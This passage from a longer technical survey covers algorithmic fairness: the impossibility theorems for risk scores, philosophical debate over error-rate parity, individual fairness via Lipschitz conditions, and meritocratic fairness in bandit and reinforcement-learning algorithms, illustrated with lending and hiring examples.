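Chouldechova showed that the false positive rate follows from three other numbers: the base rate *p*, the positive predictive value (PPV) and the false negative rate (FNR). Take a group of *n* people. Of these, *np* have the outcome, and the system flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which gives *np*(1 − FNR) true positives. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the *n*(1 − *p*) people who do not have the outcome gives the false positive rate:

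FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. This follows from how the rates are defined, so it holds for any yes-or-no prediction with at least one true positive, whether made by software or a judge.

Suppose a tool had a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 for both groups in Broward County. For Black defendants, with a base rate of 51%, the false positive rate would be 1.04 × 0.67 × 0.65, or about 45%. For white defendants, with a base rate of 39%, it would be 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.65, or about 28%. The false positive rates would differ by 17 percentage points even though the PPV and FNR were the same for both groups. ProPublica found a gap of 21 points.

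The lending example obeys the same identity, with repayment as the outcome:

- Group A: 67/33 × 17/63 × 63/67 = 17/33, or 52%.
- Group B: 46/54 × 14/36 × 36/46 = 14/54, or 26%.

The lender could equalize any two of the three rates and let the third differ. Suppose it wants both predictive parity and equal opportunity, and keeps group B's rule unchanged, with a PPV of 72% and a true positive rate of 78%. Both rates are currently higher in group A, so the lender has to select applicants less accurately there. One way is to accept only 37 of A's 50 high scorers, all 30 medium scorers and about six of the 20 low scorers. Both rates then match B's, but A's false positive rate rises to 62% and the profit on A falls from 46 to 32. It is hard to see who should want this, since thirteen high scorers lose their loans and about five of the six low scorers who gain one will default.

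### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. A score can satisfy calibration within groups and both balance conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof starts from calibration. The 30 medium scorers in group A each have a score of 0.6, so their scores add up to 30 × 0.6 = 18, and 18 of them repay. The sum of the scores equals the number of repayers at every score level, so it also does for each group as a whole, with 67 repayers in A and 46 in B.

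Now let *x* be the average score of defaulters and *y* the average score of repayers. The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. Counting up each group's total score gives one equation per group:

33x + 67y = 67

54x + 46y = 46

If *y* is not 1, the first equation makes *x*/(1 − *y*) equal to 67/33, or 2.03, and the second makes it equal to 46/54, or 0.85. The ratio cannot have both values, so *y* must be 1 and *x* must be 0. Every repayer then has a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and many values of *x* and *y* would solve them.

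When base rates are equal, the three conditions can all hold, but they do not always. Giving everyone the base rate as their score satisfies all three, though it would not help a lender tell applicants apart. Perfect prediction is not achievable in most settings where people use risk scores.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to satisfying all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Suppose the lender keeps its score calibrated and repayers average the same *y* in both groups. The average scores for defaulters then differ between the groups by (2.03 − 0.85) × (1 − *y*). To bring that difference down to 0.05, repayers would have to average about 0.96. With a more ordinary average of 0.7, the difference is 0.35. The conflict is much less severe when the base rates are close. If they were 50% and 48%, the same average of 0.7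 would leave a difference of only 0.02, which few people would worry about.

The theorem applies to any algorithm as long as prediction is imperfect and base rates differ. It also applies when scores use group membership or come from human experts, because the proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from. The first step of the proof also rules out a version of demographic parity that requires equal average scores across groups, since a calibrated score must average to each group's base rate, which is 0.67 in group A and 0.46 in group B.

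### Do both conditions matter?

Kleinberg and colleagues avoid recommending any of the three conditions over the others. Their theorem creates a moral dilemma only if fairness requires all three. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that calling a statistical incompatibility an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

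Chouldechova gives a practical reason to care about error rates. Suppose a higher-risk rating adds a year to a sentence. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would never have reoffended serve an average of 5.4 undeserved extra months, almost twice the 2.8 for their white counterparts.

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that such a gap is not unfair in itself. In Long's example, a teacher marks papers from two discussion sections. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher makes mistakes, but a B is equally reliable in both sections, since 80% of the papers that get one deserve it. Of the 10 Bs in Section 1, two are mistakes, which is 10% of that section's A papers. Of the 20 Bs in Section 2, four are mistakes, which is 40% of its A papers. Filbert, who wrote one of those four, complains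 that being in Section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

Long thinks Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about his section. The teacher would have used the same rubric in Section 1, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been there. Someone with no reason to prefer another group's treatment can't complain of unfairness between groups. Long then changes the example so that the teacher grades Section 1 more harshly and gives 12 Bs there, three of them wrongly. Students are now worse off in Section 1, even though its false positive rate is still only 15%.

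This argument is weaker than it seems, because it depends on which probability counts as Filbert's risk. Long uses 20%, the chance that a paper with a B deserved an A. But Filbert's paper deserved an A, and papers that deserved an A had a 40% chance of getting a B in his section and a 10% chance in the other. Whether he would have gained by moving depends on the reason for that difference, which we can't tell from the grade totals. If the papers that deserved an A happened to look more like B papers in Section 2, the teacher would have given his paper the same grade in either section, and Long is right. If they looked alike in both sections, the teacher must have been marking Section 2 more harshly, and Filbert has a good complaint.

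The first story is true by construction for the lender, because the lender ignores group membership. Moving a low scorer from group B to group A without changing the score would not change the lender's decision.

On Long's view, fairness requires a decision threshold that gives the right weight to each kind of mistake. Miscalibration interferes with this. If a score of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for Black defendants, a judge who detained everyone with an 8 would expose Black defendants to a 40% chance of needless detention and white defendants to a 20% chance. Long also accepts different thresholds for different groups when a mistake harms one group more, as needless detention may harm Black defendants more. The difference in harm would then justify the different thresholds, whatever the base rates were.

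In Long's most persuasive case, officials use COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of arrest. Black defendants would still have the higher false positive rate, so more of them would receive money they did not strictly need. Equalizing the rates would mean raising the risk threshold for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants at the same risk got cash. Few people who object to COMPAS's error rates would want that, which suggests that they object to the harm the errors do rather than to the inequality itself.

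Long accepts that error rates can matter indirectly. When many harmless people from a neighbourhood are already in jail, each additional mistaken detention may harm the neighbourhood more, and that would justify a higher threshold for detaining its residents.

### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further and rejects almost every group criterion. In the paper's example, each person receives a random coin and then goes at random to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm uses that number as its score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Nobody could make better predictions, and the algorithm ignores the rooms.

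Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the rates on their labels, each room has 10 heads and 10 tails, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
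| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, this algorithm satisfies only calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that, since the algorithm is perfectly fair, the other ten cannot be necessary for fairness. Error rates differ between the rooms because room B's coins are closer to even and therefore harder to predict.

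The logic is sound, because a single counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary. But if someone dealt those 40 coins at random into two rooms of 20, the chance of separating them this cleanly would be about one in 69 billion. Milder imbalances would also violate the criteria, but in a population of thousands, random assignment would keep even those small. A large and lasting gap between big groups is therefore good evidence that group membership and the features are related. Hedden accepts that violations can be evidence of unfairness, and that race, unlike a room, affects how people live and what features they have.

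Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the label on a coin describes that coin alone. A defendant's next two years happen only once, so a risk score has to estimate the probability from data on other people who resemble the defendant. They argue that this is in tension with a person's claim to be treated as an individual, and that fairness may then require further conditions, possibly including equalized odds. They say Hedden has shown, at most, that the criteria are unnecessary for predictions based on a person's own data.

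Hedden's paper partly answers the objection from Viganò and colleagues with a second version of the case, in which the people are ordinary borrowers or defendants, a calibrated algorithm scores them on ordinary features, and only the room assignments are random. The algorithm could have learned from other people's data, and its error rates could differ between rooms, but it would not wrong anyone because of their room. If judging people on others' behaviour wrongs them, it wrongs people in both rooms. So the objection may show that something is wrong with statistical prediction in general, but it gives no reason to fix that by equalising error rates between groups.

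Critics who focus on the difference between rooms and races have a better case, because they can raise two complaints that could not arise about a room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Grant about people who would repay a loan but live in a poor neighbourhood. Disadvantage has deprived them of the features that lenders look for, so they have few ways to prove that they are good risks. Lazar and Stone, cited in the same survey, argue that it is unfair to use a model that works less well for a disadvantaged group when somebody could improve it at reasonable cost.

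Calibration has problems too. Hu points out that an imperfect score calibrated for one pair of groups will not be calibrated for every other way of dividing the same people. COMPAS's results for women are an example. A lender can also achieve calibration with a score that ignores differences within a group. Suppose it kept its three-level score for group A but gave all 100 members of group B a score of 0.46, their base rate. The score would be calibrated within both groups. But the lender accepts only applicants above 0.5, so it would refuse everyone in group B, including the 20 with a 90% chance of repaying. Long and Hedden both say that calibration is not sufficient for fairness, and this case shows why error rates still need checking. The problem would be clear from the true positive rates, which would be 94% in group A and zero in group B.

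These arguments support treating unequal error rates as a reason to investigate, as Hardt and colleagues do, but not equalizing them as an end in itself. A lender that finds a gap should look for its cause and ask whether its mistakes harm one group more. Hedden adds that the remedy may lie outside the algorithm. For example, a city could keep congestion charges and offset their effect on poor drivers by cutting those drivers' taxes.

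### Ways to weaken the conflict

In response to the theorems, Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, proposes testing the criteria on matched pairs, people from each group who are alike in every respect except group membership. In the lender example, suppose that people with the same score are alike in this sense. Matching leaves 20 high, 30 medium and 20 low scorers in each group. Both groups then have a base rate of 57%, a true positive rate of 90%, a false positive rate of 47% and a positive predictive value of 72%, so equalized odds and predictive parity hold together.

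The drawback is that the comparison leaves out 30 high scorers from group A and 30 low scorers from group B, who account for the whole difference between the groups. Leaving them out is reasonable if the question is whether the lender treats similar applicants alike, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the unfairness lies in how B came to have so many low scorers. The comparison also assumes that race can be separated from things like income, which scholars who regard race as a social position would deny.

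Another response is to require something weaker than calibration. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) defines a criterion called Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equalized odds outside the trivial cases. The theorem still holds, but how much it matters now depends on how much of calibration one needs. A judge who reads a score as a probability needs it to match the actual rate of the outcome, and might be reluctant to accept a weaker criterion.

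Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, try instead to remove the cause of the conflict. The theorems treat base rates as fixed, but people respond to the rules used to judge them. If a firm rewards a skill, more workers will learn it, and the share of productive workers will rise. A firm that could steer two groups to the same base rate would meet the second exception to the theorem.

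The first result is that, in the simplest model, a firm cannot both close the gap between two groups of workers and give them equal false positive and false negative rates. The firm sees one noisy measure of each worker's productivity and hires everybody above a threshold, which it can set separately for each group. Workers decide how much to train by weighing the wage against the cost. One group is at a disadvantage, either because it starts with lower skills or because training costs it more. To close the gap, the firm has to give that group a stronger incentive to train, which requires a different threshold. But equal error rates require the same threshold for both groups.

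If workers have many skills, some of which they can improve and some of which they cannot, the firm can choose how much weight to give each skill, separately for each group. The weights on improvable skills affect how much people train, so the firm can use them to make the groups equally productive. It can even out the error rates by adjusting the weights on fixed skills, which do not affect training. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, with enough skills of both kinds, some set of weights achieves equal productivity, hiring rates, error rates and predictive values at once. With too few skills, there may be no such set.

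The proof assumes normally distributed skills, a simple formula for the cost of training and only one kind of disadvantage at a time, although a numerical example with both kinds also worked. Finding the weights in practice is harder because the firm needs a correct model of how workers will respond and a way to compute the best policy. Somerstep and colleagues assume it has both. Using different weights for each group would raise the same legal problem as using different cutoffs. The guarantee covers only the state that the labour market eventually reaches as new workers replace those who retire. People who apply before then aren't covered, and the wait could last most of a working life.

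## Treating individuals by merit in one-step choices

A lender can satisfy a group criterion and still treat two equally promising people very differently. For example, the lender's equal-opportunity rule accepts every medium scorer in group B but only about 41% of those in group A, chosen by lottery. A medium scorer in group A who loses the lottery can complain that people in group B who were no more likely to repay were certain to get a loan. Individual fairness responds to such complaints by comparing people instead of groups.

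### Similar treatment for similar people

To make precise their rule of treating similar individuals similarly, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness*, assume a distance d(x, y) between any two people, from 0 for people who are alike for the task at hand to 1 for people who are completely different. The classifier M gives each person a probability of each possible decision, and it must satisfy

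D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

D is the statistical distance between two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the difference in the chance of a yes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.

Suppose a regulator defines the distance between two applicants as the difference in their chances of repaying. High and medium scorers are then 0.3 apart, medium and low scorers 0.4, and high and low scorers 0.7. The lender's original rule breaks the condition because medium scorers always get a loan and low scorers never do. Many other rules satisfy the condition, including accepting everybody with the same probability. Dwork and colleagues let the lender pick the most profitable of these rules. Finding it is a linear program, which computers can solve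 quickly. In this example, the best rule accepts all high scorers, 70% of medium scorers and 30% of low scorers. Profit falls from 68 to 51.8, a bigger drop than any of the three group criteria caused.

The new rule also narrows the gap in selection rates from 30 percentage points (80% against 50%) to 21 (77% against 56%). Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap the condition allows is the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the least movement that would turn one group's mix of people into the other's. Turning group A's mix of scores into group B's requires moving 30% of the group from high to low, a distance of 0.7, so the earthmover distance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The condition therefore guarantees near demographic parity only if the groups are already close by the chosen distance.

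The result depends on the distance chosen. If the regulator had put applicants with different scores at a distance of 1, the lender's original rule would have passed. Dwork and colleagues admit that one of the hardest parts of their approach is justifying the assumption that a suitable distance is available. They expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose one publicly and keep it open to revision, and they suggest asking a panel of experts to judge selected pairs of people. Credit scores already give lenders something close to such a distance, although they seem to measure quality more than similarity.

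Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that a realistic distance will often not be a simple function of the features available to the classifier. A sample of judged pairs then cannot guarantee fair treatment for every pair, so the paper aims for a weaker guarantee. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) still asks what it means to be similar, and mentions Ilvento's proposal to use a human arbiter.

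### Expected reward in place of similarity

Joseph and colleagues avoid the search for a distance by using a quantity that the institution is already trying to maximise, its expected reward. (Whether that deserves to count as merit is a separate question.) For a choice among *k* options, such as one applicant from each of *k* populations, let π_i be the probability that the algorithm chooses option *i*, given everything it has observed so far, and let μ_i be that option's expected reward. The algorithm is δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round and for every pair of options *i* and *j*:

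π_i > π_j only if μ_i > μ_j.

The allowance δ covers the small chance that the data are badly misleading. The relationship between features and reward can differ between populations. For example, a college might give test scores less weight for wealthy applicants who pay for tutoring. The rule would then compare applicants' expected success at college, not their scores.

Two equally good options must have equal chances of being chosen, but a better option need not have a higher chance than a worse one, so a lottery among all applicants always satisfies the rule. For this reason, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) call the rule "weakly meritocratic" in a follow-up paper, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, and describe it as a minimal guarantee. The rule assumes that the features predict quality, and it is not guaranteed to correct biased data or past injustice.

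A lender can satisfy the merit rule but violate the Lipschitz condition. Accepting all high and medium scorers and no low scorers satisfies the merit rule, since nobody has a better chance of a loan than someone more likely to repay. It violates the Lipschitz condition under the regulator's distance because the chance of acceptance drops too sharply between medium and low scorers. The merit rule constrains only the order of people's chances, so a lender could accept an applicant with a 51% chance of repaying and refuse one with a 50% chance. The equal-opportunity lottery violates both definitions because it gives medium scorers different chances depending on their group.

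### Why ordinary learning breaks the rule

If the lender knew every option's expected reward, it could follow the merit rule without losing profit. The most profitable policy is to choose the best option and break ties by lottery, which never favours a worse option over a better one. The Lipschitz condition, by contrast, can reduce the lender's profit no matter how much the lender knows.

The problem arises while the lender is still learning. Suppose it has made many loans to medium scorers and is confident that between 55% and 65% of them repay. It has made only a few loans to low scorers, so it is confident only that their repayment rate is between 10% and 70%. A standard bandit method, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), chooses the option whose range has the highest upper end, which here is the low scorers. If the true rates are 60% and 20%, UCB chooses a worse applicant with probability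 1. The bandit algorithm in the hiring study by Li and colleagues used the same principle to explore.

Refusing to explore does not help, because a lender that only follows its current estimates may keep preferring worse applicants without discovering the mistake.

The follow-up paper by Joseph and colleagues simulates how often UCB does this. Ten people arrived in each of 10,000 rounds, and a version of UCB accepted everyone who might plausibly bring a positive reward. It refused nearly 400 people, only about 0.4% of all arrivals, in rounds in which it accepted someone less qualified. In a second simulation, of the first 25 rounds, this was more likely to happen to members of the majority group, because UCB favours people whose rewards are more uncertain and it had data on fewer members of the minority.

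Joseph and colleagues see no clear way for the rule to tolerate a few unfair rounds without permitting discrimination against an equally small group of people. If 1% of decisions may be unfair, an algorithm could treat everyone in a group that makes up 1% of applicants unfairly.

### FairBandits, step by step

Joseph and colleagues designed an algorithm called FairBandits that obeys the merit rule throughout learning. It works like this:

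1. For each option still in play, keep an estimate of its average reward and a confidence interval around the estimate. The intervals are wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they all contain the true averages in every round.
2. Find the option whose interval reaches highest.
3. Link any two options whose intervals overlap. Keep every option that a chain of links connects to the one from step 2, and drop the others for good.
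4. Choose among the remaining options with equal probability, observe the reward, and update the chosen option's interval.

Suppose the lender does not know at first how often each kind of applicant repays. It makes one loan at a time, to a high, medium or low scorer, and counts a repayment as 1 and a default as 0. The estimates below are made up, but the interval widths follow the algorithm's formula with δ = 0.05.

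| Loans so far | High scorers | Medium scorers | Low scorers | Who gets the next loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 640 | 0.65–1.00 | 0.40–0.80 | 0.05–0.45 | Each with probability 1/3 |
| About 810 | 0.69–1.00 | 0.43–0.79 | 0.04–0.40 | High or medium, each with probability 1/2 |
| About 1,210 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.46–0.74 | Dropped | High |

After 640 loans, the intervals for high and low scorers are well apart, so the lender can be confident that high scorers are better. It still has to give high and low scorers equal chances because of the medium scorers. The lender can't yet tell whether medium or high scorers are better, so it must not favour either group and their chances must be equal. The same reasoning applies to medium and low scorers, so all three groups must have equal chances. At about 810 loans, the intervals for medium and low scorers separate, and the lender no longer has to give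 high and low scorers equal chances.

In this run, FairBandits makes about 270 loans to low scorers and 470 to medium scorers before settling on high scorers. The true repayment rates are 0.9 for high scorers, 0.6 for medium scorers and 0.2 for low scorers, so the lender receives about 330 fewer repayments than if it had lent only to high scorers. Over the same period, UCB with the same intervals would typically make about 15 loans to low scorers and 60 to medium scorers, and receive about 30 fewer repayments than lending only to high scorers.

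All 75 of UCB's loans to worse applicants violate the merit rule, because UCB ranked those applicants above better ones. None of FairBandits' 740 such loans do, because a lottery chose the recipients. Yet high scorers, whom the rule is supposed to protect, get about 1,135 of the 1,210 loans under UCB and only about 470 under FairBandits. The rule keeps the algorithm from wrongly favoring worse applicants over them, but following it greatly reduces the number of loans they get. Anyone who cares mainly about whether good applicants get accepted might reasonably choose UCB.

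The result depends partly on the lender making only one loan at a time. In their follow-up paper, Joseph and colleagues also consider a lender that can accept any number of applicants. Their fair algorithm then accepts everyone who might be profitable, along with everyone chained to them. With high probability, it never turns away an applicant with a positive expected reward, so the losses from learning fall on the lender and on borrowers who should not have had a loan.

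### How the cost grows with the number of options

Researchers measure the cost of learning by regret, the total expected reward that an algorithm loses compared with always choosing the best option. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so a bound on regret is useful only once it falls below 1 per round. For FairBandits, Joseph and colleagues prove that regret over *T* rounds is at most of the order of

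√(k³ T ln(Tk/δ)).

With *k* options, the bound becomes useful after about *k*³ rounds, ignoring constants and the logarithm, while UCB needs only about *k*. For 10 options, that is about 1,000 rounds compared with 10.

The cube comes from the chaining. If all *k* options are still under consideration, each has been chosen about *T*/*k* times, so its interval is about √(k/T) wide. A chain of *k* intervals may connect the worst option to the best, so the worst could be worse by up to *k* times that width. This makes the loss per round k√(k/T), or √(k³/T), which drops below 1 when *T* exceeds *k*³.

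Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can avoid this. In their proof, option *i* has an average reward of either 1/3 + i/(3k) or 1/3 + (i + 1)/(3k), with equal probability, so any two neighbouring options have a one-in-four chance of being exactly tied. Until the algorithm can rule out a tie between neighbours, it must give them equal chances of being chosen, and therefore give all *k* options equal chances. Telling apart two averages that differ by 1/(3k) takes on the order of *k*² observations. Each option is chosen only about once every *k* rounds, so the first useful comparison takes about *k*³ rounds. During those rounds, choosing at random earns about one half per round, while the best option would earn at least two thirds.

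The ladder is a worst case, and a lender with a few clearly different kinds of applicant would learn much faster. But the follow-up by Joseph and colleagues describes a case where a fair algorithm has to choose at random forever. The options form a continuous circle, and rewards are linear in an option's position. Every option has neighbours so similar that no finite amount of data can reliably separate them, and these neighbours link all the options in a single chain.

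### Learners that report what they do not know

When applicants come with features, a lender has to learn how those features predict reward, and the amount of reward lost to fairness depends on how complicated that relationship can be. Joseph and colleagues relate this loss to an older idea, "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. For each case, a KWIK learner must either predict within a small error ε of the truth or output "I don't know" and then observe the outcome. A learner is better the fewer times it can be forced to output "I don't know".

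A lender can turn KWIK learners into a fair algorithm by running one for each population. If any learner outputs "I don't know", the lender picks an applicant at random. Otherwise, the lender puts an interval of ε on either side of each prediction and chains the intervals as in FairBandits. The algorithm loses a lot only in rounds with an "I don't know", so its regret is low if those rounds are few.

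The conversion also works in reverse, turning a fair algorithm with low regret into a way to estimate an applicant's unknown merit. The algorithm chooses between the applicant and an artificial option whose known expected reward is set in turn to 0, ε, 2ε and so on up to 1, without learning from these trials. A fair algorithm prefers an option only if it is better, so the point at which its preference switches reveals the applicant's merit. If it is indifferent at two or more levels, the prediction is "I don't know". This can't happen often, because at one of those levels the two options differ noticeably in value, and an algorithm that keeps choosing between them at random builds up regret.

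So a lender can learn fairly in a reasonable number of rounds only where it can also recognize when it knows too little to predict accurately. Linear rewards, where the expected reward is a weighted sum of *d* features, are an easy case. With *k* populations, the first fair algorithm for them had a useful guarantee after about *d*³*k*⁶ rounds, and Joseph and colleagues cut this to *d*²*k*⁴ in their follow-up. For two populations and ten features, this reduces the number of rounds from 64,000 to 1,600, ignoring constants and logarithms.

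Conjunctions are hard to learn under the merit rule. Suppose an applicant repays only if they have every feature on some unknown list, such as a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default. Without the merit rule, this is easy to learn. The lender starts by assuming that all *d* features are necessary and accepts someone who has them all. If nobody does, it picks at random, and when that person repays, it crosses off every feature they lacked. Regret is at most of the order of *k*²*d*, which is 80 for *k* = 2 populations and *d* = 20 features. But this lender is unfair while it learns, because it rejects people who would have repaid and accepts others who are no better.

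A fair algorithm's regret can be of the order of 2^*d*, which is about a million for 20 features. This can happen when applicants with the fewest features come first and all default. Each default then rules out only one new list, the one that matches that applicant's features exactly. The next applicant might still repay, so the algorithm can't safely rank them below anyone. Real applicants are unlikely to arrive in this order, so the figure shows how large regret can get under the fairness rule, not its typical size.

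### A smaller price, and a way to cheat

More recently, Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* that a merit rule reduces reward much less in an easier setting. They consider a platform that chooses which of a fixed set of sellers or video creators to show each arriving user. Their rule is stricter in one respect, since it must hold for every kind of user who could arrive, not only those who do. The setting is easier because they assume that users arrive at random, near-ties between creators are rare, and each creator is clearly the best choice for some share of users.

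For linear rewards under these conditions, the merit rule raises minimax regret from the order of log *T* to log² *T*. Minimax regret is the regret of the best possible algorithm on the problem that is worst for it. Over a million rounds, the natural logarithm of *T* is about 14, so the rule multiplies regret by about 14, ignoring constant factors. Zhang and Wang give an algorithm that achieves this rate and prove that no fair algorithm can improve on it.

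A rough calculation shows where the extra logarithm comes from. After *t* rounds, the estimates are typically off by about 1/√t. An ordinary algorithm makes mistakes mainly when two creators are closer than that, which happens for about a 1/√t share of users, with a loss of about 1/√t each time. The expected loss in round *t* is therefore about 1/*t*, and these losses add up to log *T*. A fair algorithm must be almost certain of the order before it prefers anyone, so it needs a wider margin of about √(log T / t). Its loss in round *t* is then about (log *T*)/*t*, which adds up to log² *T*.

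The same paper shows that an attacker can make a fair algorithm unfair without the platform noticing. Suppose two creators are equally good for a certain kind of user. An attacker who wants to promote one of them fakes a few early bad ratings for the other. The algorithm drops that creator for those users and never brings back an option it has dropped, so the unfairness lasts. Because the creators are equally good, the platform loses nothing, and monitoring its regret would not reveal the problem.

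Zhang and Wang prove that the attacker can cause unfair choices in a constant share of all rounds with a total amount of tampering that grows only like a power of log *T*. Regret stays of the same order as before. They prove this only for their algorithm for smooth rewards, which need not be linear. A small attack on their linear algorithm can also cause lasting unfairness, but the one they construct makes regret grow in proportion to *T*, which a platform would probably notice. The attacker in these proofs knows the true rewards and sees each choice before tampering with its result. Few real sellers could do that, although a seller could post fake ratings about a rival without knowing much.

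The platform can defend against tampering by exploring for longer and requiring wider gaps before preferring anyone. If it knows a limit *C* on the total tampering, it can keep the merit rule with regret of order log² *T* + *C* for linear rewards, and no fair algorithm can do better. In a simulation with ten options, 10,000 rounds and a tampering budget of 200, this version made far fewer unfair choices and had much lower regret than the algorithms without this protection. However, a platform rarely knows how much manipulation to expect, and Zhang and Wang leave the case of an unknown limit open.

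### Merit relative to one's own group

The merit rule described so far compares everyone's expected reward on a single scale. Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022), in *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, argue that this can be unfair when rewards are not comparable across groups. For example, a university choosing between researchers in different fields should not simply compare citation counts, which vary greatly between disciplines. Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an employer whose applicants from one ethnic group have lower expected performance because of discrimination or because they could afford less training.

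Their alternative is relative rank, the share of a person's group whose expected reward is no higher than that person's. A policy is group meritocratic fair if it always selects a candidate with the highest relative rank. For affirmative action, Dwork and colleagues had similarly suggested adjusting the distance so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group.

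In the lending example, a medium scorer from group B ranks at 80%, since 80 of B's 100 applicants have a medium or low score. A medium scorer from group A ranks at 50%, so the lender would prefer the applicant from B, although both repay with probability 0.6. A low scorer from B also ranks at 50%, the same as a medium scorer from A, but is only a third as likely to repay.

Grazzi and colleagues prove that, with one candidate from each group in every round, their policy selects every group equally often. If rewards vary continuously, a random member of any group is equally likely to have any rank within that group from 0 to 100%, so each group's candidate has the same chance of ranking highest. The proof also assumes that candidates from different groups are independent. Selecting by relative merit therefore produces demographic parity, with careful selection within each group. This answers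 the complaint that parity lets a lender choose carefully in one group and at random in the other. If the lender accepted the top half of each group, it would take A's high scorers and B's high and medium scorers, which is the parity rule that earned a profit of 62 instead of 68.

The two kinds of merit can conflict. If every member of one group has a higher expected reward than every member of the other, a reward-maximising policy always selects from the first group, while a group meritocratic policy selects equally from both. Each policy's total shortfall by the other's standard then grows at a constant rate, however long the policy learns.

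Relative rank is also harder to learn, because the employer must estimate how features predict reward and how rewards are spread within each group. Grazzi and colleagues therefore drop the merit rule's requirement of fairness in every round and instead limit the total shortfall in relative rank. They prove that, with *K* groups and *d* features, this total over *T* rounds grows no faster than about K³ + √(dT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Their algorithm always chooses by its current estimates and needs no separate exploration phase, because choosing by rank keeps selecting candidates from every group.

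The case for relative rank depends on why the groups' rewards differ. Citation counts in different fields are not directly comparable, so it is sensible to rank researchers within each field. But a loan default means the same thing in both groups, and it harms the borrower too. If a lender treated group B's low scorers as equal to group A's medium scorers, four in five of the loans to those low scorers would fail, and past injustice to group B would not make those loans easier to repay. Relative rank suits hiring better, especially if new employees can catch up once they get the training they missed. But Grazzi and colleagues assume that today's choice has no effect on future candidates, so their analysis leaves out these gains. To include them, merit would have to account for an action's long-term value.

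## Fairness defined by long-term reward

In an MDP, a hire can change who works at the firm and who applies next year, so comparing applicants only by their productivity this year leaves out part of each hire's value. Jabbari and colleagues adapted the merit rule to this setting by valuing each action at Q*(s,a), its expected discounted reward if the firm acts optimally afterwards.

Let L(s,a,h) be the probability that a learning algorithm chooses action a in state s after history h, the record of every state, action and reward so far. The algorithm is fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the possible histories, it meets this condition in every round, in every state and for every pair of actions a and a′:

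if Q*(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a′), then L(s,a,h) ≥ L(s,a′,h).

As in the one-step rule, the algorithm must choose equally good actions with equal probability. The rule uses the true Q* values. The algorithm starts without these values, but it must satisfy the rule whichever MDP it is in.

The one-step merit rule would work badly in reinforcement learning because it would ban any policy that gives up reward now to get more later. Jabbari and colleagues object that such sacrifices are often necessary when the aim is long-term reward. They also think anyone arguing about whether a decision is fair should consider its long-term impact.

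### Two pools of applicants

Suppose a firm fills one post a year from pool A or pool B. Hiring from A brings a reward of 0.3 and changes nothing. Hiring from B brings only 0.2, because the firm has to learn how to train these recruits, but from then on the firm earns 0.35 every year. With γ = 0.9, the long-term values are:

- Pool B: 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.35/(1 − 0.9) = 3.35
- Pool A: 0.3 + 0.9 × 3.35 = 3.315

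The value of A includes 3.35 because Q* is calculated as if the firm makes the better choice next year. Since B has the higher long-term value, the firm may not hire from A with a higher probability than from B. The one-step rule forbids hiring from B with a higher probability than from A, since 0.3 is more than 0.2. To satisfy both rules, the firm would have to hire from A and B with equal probability.

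As in the earlier hiring example, the answer depends on the discount factor:

| γ | Long-term value of A | Long-term value of B | What the long-term rule forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Favouring B |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | Favouring B |
| 2/3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Favouring either |
| 0.9 | 3.315 | 3.35 | Favouring A |
| 0.99 | 34.80 | 34.85 | Favouring A |

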